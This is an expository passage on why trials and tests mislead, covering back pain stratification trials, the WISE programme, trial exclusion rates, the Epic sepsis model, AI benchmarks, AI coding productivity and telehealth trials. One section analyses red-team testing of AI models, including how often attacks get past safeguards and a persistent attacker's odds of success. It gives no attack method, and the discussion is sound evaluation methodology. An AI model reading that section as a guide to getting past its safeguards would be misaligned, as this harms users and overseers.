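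*Stratified care to prevent chronic low back pain in high-risk patients* reports that TARGET detected no difference in how many patients developed chronic pain. Among high-risk patients, 50% developed it under each type of care, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Targeted Interventions to Prevent Chronic Low Back Pain in High-Risk Patients (TARGET)*, and disability levels were also similar. Officials at the trial's funder thought that too few patients had responded, and too few had received the treatment as planned, to justify a formal statistical comparison, but the investigators disagreed.

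A smaller randomised trial also found no benefit. *Effect of risk stratified care on disability among adults* reports that, among the 270 people analysed, disability after a year was the same with and without the scoring. But only 21 participants were at high risk, so the trial provides little evidence about the patients for whom the special physiotherapy was designed.

### How much does low uptake explain?

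Suppose the special physiotherapy improves a high-risk patient's disability score by 2.5 points, the smallest difference that Hay and colleagues considered clinically important. Suppose also that high-risk patients are as likely as others to be scored, and that everyone referred completes the treatment. With the Pittsburgh figures, the benefit formula then gives an average improvement across all high-risk patients of 0.378 × 0.421 × 2.5, or about 0.4 points, which few patients or doctors would notice.

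TARGET could not have shown all of this loss, because it compared only high-risk patients whom staff had already scored. Among those patients the expected benefit would be 0.421 × 2.5, or about 1.1 points. A trial in ordinary clinics can therefore still overstate the benefit to everyone who attends them. In MATCH, doctors prescribed the same treatments as before, so the scheme could hardly have helped, however good the treatments were.

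Low uptake explains the TARGET result less fully. Many high-risk patients in Pittsburgh who did not get the special physiotherapy were referred for the ordinary kind. Clinics in the new scheme referred 59.2% of high-risk patients to some form of physiotherapy, compared with 30.2% in the comparison clinics. This gap of 29 percentage points is close to the 32-point rise in IMPaCT Back. If more referrals produced the improvement in England, a similar increase might have been expected to help in Pittsburgh.

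This could be because Pittsburgh was only one of TARGET's sites, a referral does not guarantee that a patient attends, and the English figure included medium-risk patients. The English study may also have overestimated the scheme's benefit. It had no comparison group, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have affected its result.

In MATCH's comparison clinics, where nobody had any training, patients in the later period improved by about 0.55 points more than patients in the earlier one. This could easily be chance, since the confidence interval included zero. But a before-and-after study of those clinics alone would have found a gain about four-fifths the size of the 0.7 points in IMPaCT Back, with no new treatment to explain it.

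These studies therefore give little reason to blame randomisation for misleading results. All three trials were randomised, but STarT Back found a benefit, while the American trials, MATCH and TARGET, found that the scheme brought no detectable benefit in ordinary clinics. The more important difference was that a research clinic scored and assessed every patient in STarT Back, whereas the American trials relied on busy staff with other priorities. The critique of trials applies to arrangements like those in STarT Back, which researchers can change while still assigning patients or clinics at random.

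Even the American clinics had more help than most clinics would get. Cherkin and colleagues doubted that most American primary care practices could have run the programme even if it had worked.

### Training practices to support self-management

The second worked example was WISE (Whole System Informing Self-management Engagement). It trained general practices in north-west England to help patients manage diabetes, chronic lung disease or irritable bowel syndrome. Practices also received guidebooks for patients, a directory of local support groups, and a form called PRISMS, on which patients noted what troubled them most, to discuss at their appointment.

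The researchers used Normalisation Process Theory from the start. *Delivering the WISE (Whole Systems Informing Self-Management Engagement) training package* (Kennedy, Chew-Graham and colleagues, 2010) describes how the theory led them to keep simplifying the training and to link it to everyday work. When they tried it out, only two of the 14 eligible practices agreed to take part. The researchers recorded 54 consultations by 15 clinicians after the training and found that the clinicians rarely used the tools openly and missed chances to discuss what support patients needed. The team simplified the course again, arranged for patients to expect a change in their care, and went on to a full trial.

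Murray and colleagues used WISE to illustrate the second gate, which concerns the trial's procedures. The trial team simplified the consent process, paid patients to return questionnaires, gave practice staff protected time for training, and took over patient follow-up. Bower, Kennedy and colleagues (2012), in *A cluster randomised controlled trial of the clinical and cost-effectiveness*, planned to recruit 40 practices and train half of them a year after the rest, using the later group as the comparison. They chose general practice partly because most people with a long-term condition visit their practice at least once a year, so the programme could reach nearly all of them.

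*Implementation of a self-management support approach (WISE) across a health system* (Kennedy, Rogers and colleagues, 2014) reports that WISE had "no effect whatsoever" on patients' outcomes after 12 months. Staff from 31 practices had engaged with the training but made only patchy use of the tools. Nurses found that the guidebooks fitted their work, but they rarely used the PRISMS form. Many staff thought they already supported self-management, and practices prioritised the clinical tasks the health service paid them for. The 24 patients the researchers interviewed had noticed no change in their care and did not see a general practice as the place to get help with self-management.

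WISE could reach nearly everyone, but few patients received it in full. The second gate worked, since the trial ran to the end and gave a usable result. The first gate is harder to judge. The pilot had already shown that clinicians were not using the tools, which in hindsight looks like a reason to stop. But at the time, the team had seen only two practices, had good evidence for the separate parts of the programme, and had a redesign to try. Murray and colleagues recommend trying a redesign before abandoning an intervention, so the decision to continue was consistent with their advice.

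It is also not obvious that stopping the trial would have been better. British policy assumed that general practices could provide this support, and Kennedy and colleagues concluded from the failure of WISE that the assumption was probably wrong. Abandoning the trial would have saved money but left policymakers with weaker evidence against that assumption.

### Robotic surgery

In the third example, a health board in Italy used the theory to prepare for robotic urological surgery, in which a surgeon operates through robotic instruments, rather than to make a decision about a trial. Murray and colleagues report that surgeons offered the technology would probably be keen to learn it, while surgeons at other hospitals might hesitate to send their patients away. They expected an elite group of surgeons to form and to attract patients, research money and prestige. The board could then plan training,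 audit the results, and monitor whether patients had equal access.

Robotic surgery has since become a common way to remove the prostate in many wealthy countries. This fits the expectation that surgeons would be enthusiastic, but it does not show whether the more specific concerns about Italian hospitals without the equipment were justified.

The example also shows a weakness in using likely normalisation to decide what deserves a trial. Hospitals that bought the equipment could expect more patients, so they had a reason to adopt it whether or not those patients did better than after ordinary surgery. An expensive, prestigious technology could therefore pass the first gate easily.

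### Prediction and explanation

| Example | What the analysis found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Back pain | GPs saw little point in the tool and did not refer patients | Referral and disability improved in IMPaCT Back, which was not randomised; MATCH and TARGET found no benefit |
| WISE | The trial was workable after changes to its procedures | The trial finished and found no effect; practices made little use of the tools |
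| Robotic surgery | Surgeons offered the technology would be keen; others might not refer patients | Robotic prostate surgery became common in many countries |

Three cases that the theory's supporters chose from their own experience could not establish its accuracy, even if all had turned out as expected. None led to a stopped trial, so they provide no evidence on whether the check stops the right trials. The back pain analysis also described GPs who had already been using the tool, which makes it closer to a diagnosis than a forecast. Murray and colleagues did not state, for any of the cases, how likely success was or what result would count against their judgement.

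A critic could say the theory explains failure better than it predicts it, and the back pain study gives this some support. Murray and colleagues found problems under all four of the theory's components. Sanders and colleagues, who interviewed GPs in the same study, found that coherence described what they saw but found little evidence for the other three. They argued that the other components assume a high degree of coherence, which these GPs never reached. Both accounts are reasonable, which shows how far two teams using the theory can differ even about past events.

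Much of the theory's use has been explanatory. *Process evaluation for complex interventions in primary care* (May, Mair and colleagues, 2007) applied the earlier version to trials of problem-solving therapy and nurse-led heart failure clinics, to understand how the work of delivering them had gone. *Using Normalization Process Theory in feasibility studies and process evaluations* (May, Cummings and colleagues, 2018) describes a large body of later research, including feasibility studies, which take place before a full trial and so offer a chance to predict. But such a study tests the theory only if the researchers record a prediction and someone later compares it with what happened.

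The theory did identify obstacles that turned up again elsewhere. English GPs were short of time and thought back pain unimportant, and Middleton and colleagues found much the same in Pittsburgh, where one member of staff said that back pain was not among the clinic's many top priorities. Middleton and colleagues used a different framework, though, so people can find these obstacles without this particular theory. Knowing about the obstacles was also not enough to overcome them. TARGET's designers moved the scoring away from doctors to save time, but then found that patients would not tell anyone except a doctor about their backs.

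Asking whether people support a scheme can also mislead. Cherkin and colleagues report that clinicians in MATCH were highly engaged, and the organisation's leaders fully backed the programme. Anyone judging by this support would have expected the programme to succeed.

A questionnaire called NoMAD might make a fairer test possible. In *Improving the normalization of complex interventions*, Finch, Rapley and colleagues (2013) set out to develop it from the theory to measure normalisation. Researchers could survey staff at many clinics before a new service begins, record which clinics they expect to keep it going, and check a year or two later which ones did. A programme like TARGET would suit this well, because the Pittsburgh clinics had the same tool and support, yet the share of patients they scored ranged from 14.7% to 64.7%. If the clinics with better answers at the start did no better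 later, the questionnaire would have little value as a forecast.

The test would also have to do better than always predicting failure. If most new interventions fail to become routine, that prediction will usually be right, but it will not help anyone choose which trials to run. To find out whether the test predicts which interventions will become routine, researchers would have to let some of those it rejects go ahead and count how many become routine anyway.

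## Who and what a test covers

The American back pain trials disappointed partly because few patients got the treatment, but a test can mislead even when every patient gets it in full. Its patients may differ from those who will use the treatment later, or the researchers may measure something other than what patients and doctors want. Clinicians in the British telehealth projects left patients out while the projects were running, but most selection happens earlier, when researchers write a trial's entry criteria.

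### How many patients would a trial turn away?

*Exclusion rates in randomized controlled trials of treatments for physical conditions* (He, Morales and Guthrie, 2020) reviewed 50 studies that counted how many ordinary patients would have failed the entry criteria of trials for their illness. The studies covered 305 trials and 31 conditions. In the median trial, 77.1% of patients would have failed. The median was 96% for asthma and 83% for high blood pressure, but 35% for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Recent trials were not significantly more inclusive than those of the 1990s.

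Many trials excluded people because of their age, their other illnesses or the other drugs they took, but severity criteria usually favoured patients whose disease was worse or less well controlled. Trials therefore tend to enrol people who have a bad case of the disease being studied but are otherwise fairly healthy.

The 77.1% figure could be too high or too low. Some of the studies compared a trial with patients for whom its treatment was not really intended, which inflates the exclusion rate. In the comparisons that He and colleagues judged least open to bias, the average was 59.9%. But most of the studies checked only some of each trial's criteria, so they probably missed some exclusions.

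Eligible patients join a trial only if they are asked and agree. *A literature review on the representativeness of randomized controlled trial samples* (Kennedy-Martin, Curtis and colleagues, 2015) covered 52 studies in cardiology, mental health and cancer, 25 of which compared actual trial participants with ordinary patients. The ordinary patients were often older and had more illnesses. In 37 of the 52 studies, the researchers concluded that the trial samples were unrepresentative or that the differences could limit how far the results applied. This is a count of researchers' opinions, though, and they may be more likely to study the question where they already suspect a problem.

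### When a different mix changes the answer

A trial that excludes most patients can still correctly predict the treatment's effect on them if they respond as the participants did. With two kinds of patient, the error is the difference between one kind's share in the trial and its share in the clinic, multiplied by the difference in how the two kinds respond, so it is zero if either difference is zero.

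The right decision can change if a treatment's effect differs greatly between kinds of patient and the mix of patients in routine use is very different from the mix in the trial. Suppose doctors can prescribe anti-clotting drugs for longer than usual after fitting a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open. For every 100 patients with an old type of stent, the longer treatment prevents three heart attacks and causes two serious bleeds. Newer stents cause fewer clots, so for every 100 patients with those, it prevents only one heart attack and still causes two bleeds. In a trial where 80% of patients have old stents, the longer treatment prevents 2.6 heart attacks per 100 patients, more than the two bleeds it causes. Once only 10% of patients have old stents, it prevents 1.2. Anyone who considers a serious bleed as bad as a heart attack should then stop recommending it, although its effect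 on each kind of patient hasn't changed.

Something similar may have happened to the DAPT Study, which tested 30 months of treatment with two anti-clotting drugs against 12 months. *Estimation of DAPT Study Treatment Effects in Contemporary Clinical Practice* (Butala, Faridi and colleagues, 2022) compared 8,864 of the study's American participants with 568,540 patients from a 2016–17 registry. The registry patients had more coexisting illnesses, were more likely to have come to hospital with a heart attack, and more often had newer stents.

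The researchers then reweighted the trial, giving participants more weight if similar people were more common in the registry than in the trial, and less if they were rarer. After reweighting, the longer treatment reduced heart attacks by an estimated 0.97 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from a reduction of 2.75 points to an increase of 0.18, so it was reasonable to seriously doubt the benefit. Bleeding rose by 2.42 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

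Reweighting usually widens a confidence interval, because a few participants come to represent many patients. The loss of statistical significance therefore does not by itself show that the benefit disappeared. The method can also adjust only for recorded characteristics, and it cannot account for groups the trial left out altogether, such as people over 80 if none took part.

A more realistic mix of patients can also make a treatment look better. *Linking clinical trial data with real-world data for enhanced clinical evidence generation* (Meinecke, Diaz-Decaro and colleagues, 2026) describes the same exercise for trials that compared replacing a heart valve through a catheter with replacing it by surgery. Patients in Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, were more often frail than those in the trials. When researchers reweighted the results to match the Medicare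 patients, the estimated reduction in deaths and strokes from the catheter method grew from 8.4% to 11.4%.

Comparisons that use records of ordinary care directly are harder to interpret. *Do trial benefits predict real-world gains in metastatic castration resistant prostate cancer* reports that when researchers compared users of some cancer drugs with patients from before the drugs' launch, the drugs seemed to work better in ordinary use than in trials. They looked less effective when the comparison patients came from after the launch, perhaps because doctors gave the drugs to the sickest people. The paper describes earlier reviews of the gap between trials and ordinary use as mixed. A high exclusion rate is a good reason to doubt the size of a trial's result, but it does not show whether the result is too high or too low.

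### The Epic sepsis model

Tests of software that predicts illness have the same problem. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores a patient's risk of sepsis from their health record. Hundreds of American hospitals started using it.

Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

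Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations and found 0.63. According to the summary in *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the model missed 67% of sepsis cases and still raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of this first version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, so the result depended heavily on the hospital.

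*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons for the gap. The model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model could score well by picking up that suspicion. Epic had also checked the model's predictions against an outcome that was not a clinical definition of sepsis, and the model did not transfer well from one hospital to another. Both kinds of selection, of patients and of the outcome, thus affected Epic's own figures.

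In 2022 Epic released a second version, which addressed these criticisms and which each hospital could tune on its own past patients. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found 0.82 to 0.92, so this time the test supported the developer's figures. The old version, which ran in the background on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84.

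A model with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms when a disease is rare. At a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour and had no blood count yet, because the model's earliest scores were unreliable. This excluded 30.1% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. If those cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases there, although a warning might have helped little when patients were already so obviously ill. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

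The new version's results also vary with the mix of patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested it on 198,494 visits to a group of hospitals around Boston and found an AUROC of 0.89. But in 68% of those visits, the patient went home from the emergency department. Only 0.3% of these patients had sepsis, and most were easy to tell apart from patients who did. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, 10% of whom had sepsis, the AUROC was 0.75. A hospital that wants to use the model on its wards should expect an AUROC closer to 0.75.

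For the same reason, the rise from 0.63 in 2021 to 0.89 in 2026 is not a fair measure of Epic's progress, because the earlier test covered hospitalisations and the later one also included all the people who went home. Wong and colleagues made a much fairer comparison by running both versions on the same patients.

The result also depended on the choice of outcome. Dutta and colleagues tested the same model on the same visits and found an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used. None of these figures measures whether patients got treatment sooner or were more likely to survive, which is what a hospital buys the model for.

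### How benchmarks select their tasks

AI benchmarks have entry criteria too. Their designers usually want tasks with answers a program can check, which rules out a lot of work on which experts disagree. They drop ambiguous questions, and they favour tasks hard enough to separate the best models, much as trials favour patients with severe disease. Many reuse exam questions because the answers are already written. These choices are sensible, but the resulting tasks can be quite unlike what users ask for. A model may do worse on hard puzzles than on routine office letters, or better on tidy exam questions than on a confused email with half the facts missing.

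A benchmark's construct validity depends on how its designer defines an ability such as "medical reasoning", and on whether the tasks require that ability and the scoring rewards it. An exam question about a patient normally supplies the relevant facts, whereas a doctor has to find them out by asking. A high exam score may therefore be weak evidence that a model can assess a patient. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes et al., 2026) cites research in which models that appeared competent in exams often failed to take a proper medical history. It also cites a 2025 review of 519 studies of language models in medicine, only 5% of which used data from the care of real patients.

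Tests of AI agents have been similarly narrow. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers published between January 2023 and April 2025 and found that 83% used technical measures such as accuracy or speed. Only 30% looked at human factors such as trust or fit with existing work, 30% looked at economic effects, and 5% followed anything over time. These percentages are rough. The paper reports that 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry papers used technical measures, but both figures can't be higher than the overall 83% unless some papers belonged to neither group. Still, the gap between 83% and 30% is too wide for some miscounting to explain.

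Unell and colleagues studied how staff at an academic medical centre rated answers from a language model built into the patient records. Staff could give each answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and might reject even a correct answer if it did not suit their needs. The researchers trained a separate program to predict rejections before the model had answered. Its predictions were better when it was given the person's job and department as well as the question. A benchmark that contains only questions and correct answers cannot show how rejections vary with the user's job and department.

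Data from real use also have selection problems. Staff rated only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions. Junior doctors used the system often but seldom rated it, while nurses rated it much more readily. An average of the ratings would therefore give too much weight to staff who rate readily.

The comparison with trials works well when people read a benchmark score as a forecast of usefulness. The score is an average over a mix of tasks, so it changes if users bring a different mix, just as a trial's average result changes with a different mix of patients. AI testers are in some ways worse off than trial researchers. He and colleagues could check a trial's criteria against records of real people with asthma, but no such records exist for a new general-purpose system. Developers can replay conversations with earlier models, though a more capable system may attract different requests.

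### From code written to software released

Software development shows how much the choice of outcome can matter. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had not adopted it and had been similarly active a year earlier, then compared how the two developers' output changed.

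The researchers looked at successive stages of the work, including commits (saved sets of changes to the code) and releases (packaged versions for people to use). The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside the developer | Autonomous agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
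| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not estimated | about 30% |

AI appears to have nearly tripled output if we count commits, but to have raised it by less than a third if we count releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes. If reviewers work no faster than before, the extra code mostly waits for review.

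The contrast between 180% and 30% is somewhat exaggerated. The larger figure includes autonomous agents, but the smaller one counts no effect from them because they could not publish releases themselves. Without autonomous agents, the increase in commits is about 145%, still far above 30%. The totals also add estimates for developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022 to estimates for a different group who adopted agents in 2025.

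The mix of developers also affects these results. With agents that work alongside the developer, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. The average counts everyone equally, so going from one commit a week to two affects it as much as going from 100 to 200. The figures for releases cover only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool. For the coding agent Claude Code, they cover 2,800 adopters, compared with 17,346 for commits. However, Demirer and colleagues found the same decline from code to releases at different levels of activity, so the mix of developers is unlikely to explain most of it.

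They also looked at four large software marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. Many of the extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet, but the data were not enough to distinguish these explanations.

The study was observational, so some of the increase may reflect developers who adopted a tool just as they became busier. Adopters of Docker, a programming tool without AI, also made 23% more commits in the long run. The data on adopters end in December 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap to narrow if AI takes over more of the later stages. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer attributes the gap to ways of working that predate AI, which companies could change.

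A coding benchmark usually checks whether a piece of code passes its tests, which is an early stage in this process. The study shows that a buyer could accurately forecast how much more code a team would write and still badly overestimate how much more software the team would release. The study did not include benchmark scores, so it cannot show how well any particular benchmark predicts releases.

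### Why red-team prompts are unrepresentative on purpose

Red-teamers choose prompts that might cause a failure, so their prompts don't resemble ordinary use. Suppose one ordinary conversation in a million leads a model to give dangerous instructions. A tester who read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 1% chance of seeing this happen, but a red team looking for the failure may find it in an afternoon. When Unell and colleagues analysed real use of the hospital system, they sensibly removed 11 queries that came from red-teaming.

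The price of this method is that it does not show how common a failure will be. That depends on two numbers:

failure rate in use = share of conversations with such an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

If 20% of attempts to provoke a failure succeed and one conversation in 10,000 contains an attempt, the failure will occur in one conversation in 50,000. If only one in a million contains an attempt, it will occur in one in five million. A red team can at best estimate how often attempts succeed, and only for attackers about as skilled as its own members. Estimating how often people make such attempts requires data on use.

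The comparison with trials is therefore much weaker for red-team tests than for benchmarks. A trial with unusual patients may give a wrong estimate of the benefit to ordinary ones, but a red team looks for failures rather than estimating an average, and more typical prompts would make it worse at finding them. A closer medical parallel is a study that gives animals very high doses of a drug to find out which organs it can damage. Red teams can still have poor coverage if they try too few kinds of attack. A team that works only in English may miss a failure that appears in other languages, however many prompts it writes.

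Using a red team's success rate as a measure of risk raises the same selection problem. If 2% of attacks get through, that does not mean 2% of users will see a harmful answer, since most users never attack the system. The rate can also understate the risk from a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about an 87% chance of getting through at least once.

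## Help that is present in the test and missing in use

A test can mislead even when it covers the right patients or tasks, because people in the test do work that nobody will do afterwards. Researchers telephone patients who forget an appointment. A grant pays for the equipment and for nurses to read the results. Clinics that volunteer often have a manager who wants the project to succeed. Most of this would count as collective action in Normalisation Process Theory, which means the work of carrying out an intervention, and much of it stops when the study ends.

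If 100 patients measure their blood pressure at home each morning and a nurse takes two minutes to check each reading, the checks take three hours and 20 minutes a day. A trial can hire someone to do this. After the trial, the clinic has to find those hours among staff whose days are already full. If it can't, patients will go on sending readings that nobody looks at, and the same equipment will do much less good.

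Most tests of an AI model leave out the user's work. The tester writes a clear question, includes the relevant facts and grades the answer. In ordinary use, the user has to work out what to ask, judge whether the answer is right and act on it. An AI test that omits this work can overstate the model's benefit, as a health trial can when it adds workers who are absent from routine use.

### The Whole System Demonstrator

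The Whole System Demonstrator, one of the largest trials of telehealth, shows how hard it can be to separate a technology from the trial around it. *Effect of telehealth on use of secondary care and mortality* (Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues, 2012) describes the trial, which recruited 3,230 people with diabetes, heart failure or chronic lung disease from 179 general practices in three areas of England. The researchers randomly assigned whole practices to telehealth or usual care. Patients with telehealth measured their blood sugar, blood oxygen or weight at home up to five days a week. The equipment sent the readings to a monitoring centre, where nurses decided whether to respond.

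This was a pragmatic trial. The researchers accepted patients regardless of their other physical illnesses and let each area choose its own equipment and monitoring system. The results after 12 months looked impressive.

| Outcome over 12 months | Telehealth | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients admitted to hospital | 42.9% | 48.2% |
| Emergency admissions per person | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Days in hospital per person | 4.87 | 5.68 |
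| Patients who died | 4.6% | 8.3% |

If telehealth caused the whole difference in deaths, it prevented about one death a year for every 27 patients. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers had reason to be cautious because of the timing of hospital admissions. In the usual-care group, emergency admissions rose from 0.13 per person in the quarter before the trial to 0.18 in the first quarter of the trial. When the researchers left out the first three months, the difference in the share of patients admitted was no longer statistically significant.

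The way the trial recruited patients may have caused this rise. Before patients joined, members of the project team, sometimes including clinical staff, visited them at home. Steventon and colleagues suggest that these visitors may have noticed untreated health problems. If a patient was getting telehealth, the visitors could leave the problems to the telehealth nurses, but they may have sent patients without telehealth to hospital. Those patients may also have become anxious when they learned they would have to wait a year for the equipment. Telehealth may therefore have different effects in routine practice, as Steventon and Bardsley (2012) warn in *The impact of telehealth on use of hospital care and mortality*, a summary for the Nuffield Trust, a health policy charity.

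As an invented example, suppose the visits uncover a problem in six of every 100 patients. Doctors admit all six under usual care, but only one with telehealth. The trial will correctly find that telehealth prevents five admissions per 100 patients. In routine use, however, only telehealth patients get the visit, so other patients' problems stay hidden, at least for a while. The telehealth patients will then have one more admission per 100 than the others. Randomisation does not prevent this, because both groups in the trial received the visit.

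The way the researchers counted events may also have contributed. They started from the day of the visit for patients with usual care, but from the day of installation for patients with telehealth. An admission soon after the visit would therefore be counted for a usual-care patient, but could be missed for a telehealth patient who was still waiting for the equipment. Steventon and colleagues do not list this among their explanations, and the size of any effect would depend on how long patients waited.

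Recruiters also often knew which group a practice was in, so they could have chosen different kinds of patient for each. The two groups looked similar at the start. The difference in deaths remained after the researchers adjusted for each patient's predicted risk of an emergency admission, but they could not get a fuller adjustment to work. The lower death rate is encouraging evidence for telehealth, but the trial itself may have changed the care of both groups.

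In *Cost effectiveness of telehealth for patients with long term conditions* (2013), Henderson, Knapp and colleagues included in the service's cost the staff who monitored patients, their supervisors, training, installation and project management. They left out staff who worked only on recruitment or evaluation. This follows the distinction that Murray and colleagues drew between an intervention and its trial. The local nurses who monitored patients spent about two minutes a day on each patient.

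Henderson and colleagues measured the benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. Telehealth patients gained 0.012 QALYs more than the others, equivalent to a little over four days of full health. Each extra QALY cost £92,000. The service had only an 11% chance of being good value at £30,000 per QALY, around the most that Britain's health service usually pays.

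A gain of four days is hard to reconcile with a near halving of deaths. The cost study covered 965 patients and relied on what they reported at 12 months, so it probably left out most of those who had died, along with much of any benefit from preventing deaths, and may therefore have undervalued telehealth. Henderson and colleagues calculated that the cost would fall to £12,000 per QALY if equipment became 80% cheaper and the monitoring centres ran at full capacity. The trial's finding on cost therefore depended partly on how efficiently a new service ran in its first years.

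### When the trial staff left

Hendy, Chrysanthaki and colleagues (2012), in *An organisational analysis of the implementation of telecare and telehealth*, followed the organisations that ran the Whole System Demonstrator. Their 115 interviews between 2008 and 2011 covered both telehealth and telecare (the remote monitoring of people's safety at home). England's Department of Health had chosen its three areas by competition, partly because they seemed most likely to succeed, and gave them money and a team of management consultants.

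Much of this help was temporary. The areas had hired many people for the trial, and most had little chance of staying once recruitment ended. In Newham, a London borough, nearly all the staff were temporary consultants, and all but two had left by the time Hendy and colleagues wrote their paper. The people who knew how to find suitable patients, install the equipment and solve problems took that knowledge with them.

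The trial's procedures were also hard to keep afterwards. Before the trial, local staff who visited people at home, such as occupational therapists, had identified who needed remote care. For the trial, the teams recruited mostly from general practice lists. One senior manager said they later had to "unpick all the processes" because the trial's procedures were poor ways to run a service. Managers wanted to concentrate on patients who would benefit most, which meant taking some trial participants off telehealth.

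But the trial also held the service back. Staff could see that some procedures were expensive or worked badly, but they could not change them without affecting the evaluation. A policy adviser thought the areas would have been offering something better by then if the researchers had left them alone. Because the trial gave the areas more staff and money than usual but less freedom to use them well, it is unclear whether it made telehealth look better or worse overall than an ordinary service would have.

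Some benefits did last. The areas kept equipment and infrastructure, and several clinicians who had doubted telehealth became enthusiastic about it. Many interviewees thought only a large randomised trial could have persuaded doctors elsewhere.

The government tried to spread telehealth before the cost results were out. In late 2012 the Department of Health announced that seven "pathfinder" areas would sign contracts allowing 100,000 people to benefit in 2013. Through a programme called 3millionlives, it hoped to reach 3 million by 2017. The Whole System Demonstrator had given its areas government money and consultants, but the pathfinders were to get equipment from technology companies at no upfront cost.

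Few of the planned contracts came about. Digital Health's *3ML pathfinder programme under review* reported in 2013 that only one pathfinder, Worcestershire, had invited bids that year. Worcestershire gave up because no supplier would share the financial risk. Another area lost its funding when new local managers did not think the scheme was good value. NHS England, which had taken over the programme, then dropped the pathfinder model. In Digital Health's *3ML pathfinder project put out of misery*, a spokeswoman described the figure of 100,000 as an ambition rather than a target.

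The lack of trial staff and money probably contributed to this failure, but the pathfinders may also have stalled because the case for telehealth was weak. Digital Health's *Keogh calls for TECS support* mentions both the slow uptake and the disappointing evidence from the later studies. By March 2013, local managers could read that telehealth cost three times what the health service would normally pay for the same benefit. If they turned it down for that reason, they were using the trial's results sensibly, so a failure to spread does not by itself show that a trial misled anyone.

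Remote monitoring did spread later, with new help. NHS England's *Supporting care with remote monitoring* reports that a nationally funded programme supported more than 487,000 people with remote monitoring or other digital home care between November 2020 and January 2023. This period included the COVID-19 pandemic, when patients and doctors had a strong reason to avoid meeting in person. The figure does not show whether the people supported did better, or whether local services would have paid for this care themselves.

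A telehealth service in Merseyside has run for more than a decade. It covers the same three conditions as the Whole System Demonstrator and grew rapidly during the pandemic. *Telehealth to reduce compound pressures on the National Health Service* is a 2026 plan to study whether the service reduces unplanned use of health care and is worth its cost. So telehealth can become routine while its value is still uncertain.

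### The same equipment at seven sites

The amount of help can also differ between groups in the same trial. SUPPORT-HF2 recruited 202 people with heart failure at seven sites in the United Kingdom. Everyone got a tablet computer, a blood pressure monitor and scales, and sent in readings every day. In one group, software ranked the patients by risk, and a central team of a cardiologist and specialist nurses recommended changes to their treatment. The comparison group got automatic messages to contact their usual clinician if a reading was out of range.

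Both groups had the same equipment, so the trial tested what the software and specialists added. It found no significant difference between the groups in its main outcome, the share of patients on the best recommended treatment. Papoutsi, A’Court and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the mixed findings of a randomised controlled trial of telehealth*, interviewed and observed 51 patients, carers, clinicians and researchers to find out why.

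The sites ran quite different services. Some quickly used the central team to fill large gaps in local care, while others treated it as a useful addition for selected patients. Elsewhere, staff resisted the new arrangement and hardly used the technology. One area already had specialist nurses in the community, and the central team's advice did not fit well with theirs. The written entry criteria were the same everywhere, but clinicians judged 126 of the 363 eligible patients, or 35%, to be unsuitable.

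The specialists also depended on other people to act on their advice. When they thought a patient needed a different dose, they wrote to the patient's GP. A study nurse then checked that someone had followed the advice, either through a message from the patient or at a review every three months. Without that nurse, an ordinary service might not notice when a GP hadn't acted on a letter. In the Pittsburgh back pain trial, doctors referred well under half of high-risk patients even though someone looked for missing referrals every day.

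Differences like these can hide a real benefit. Suppose the central team raises the share of patients on the best treatment by 12 percentage points at three sites and has no effect at the other four. If the sites are the same size, the average gain is about five points, which a trial of 202 patients could easily miss. A manager who read only the average would not learn that the service worked well in places with no specialist nurses.

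This explanation is plausible, but the interviews can't confirm it. The sites averaged about 29 patients each, too few to show whether sites that used the central team more got better results. Researchers who look for local differences after a disappointing trial will nearly always find some. The specialists' advice may instead have added little for patients who already had monitoring and automatic messages.

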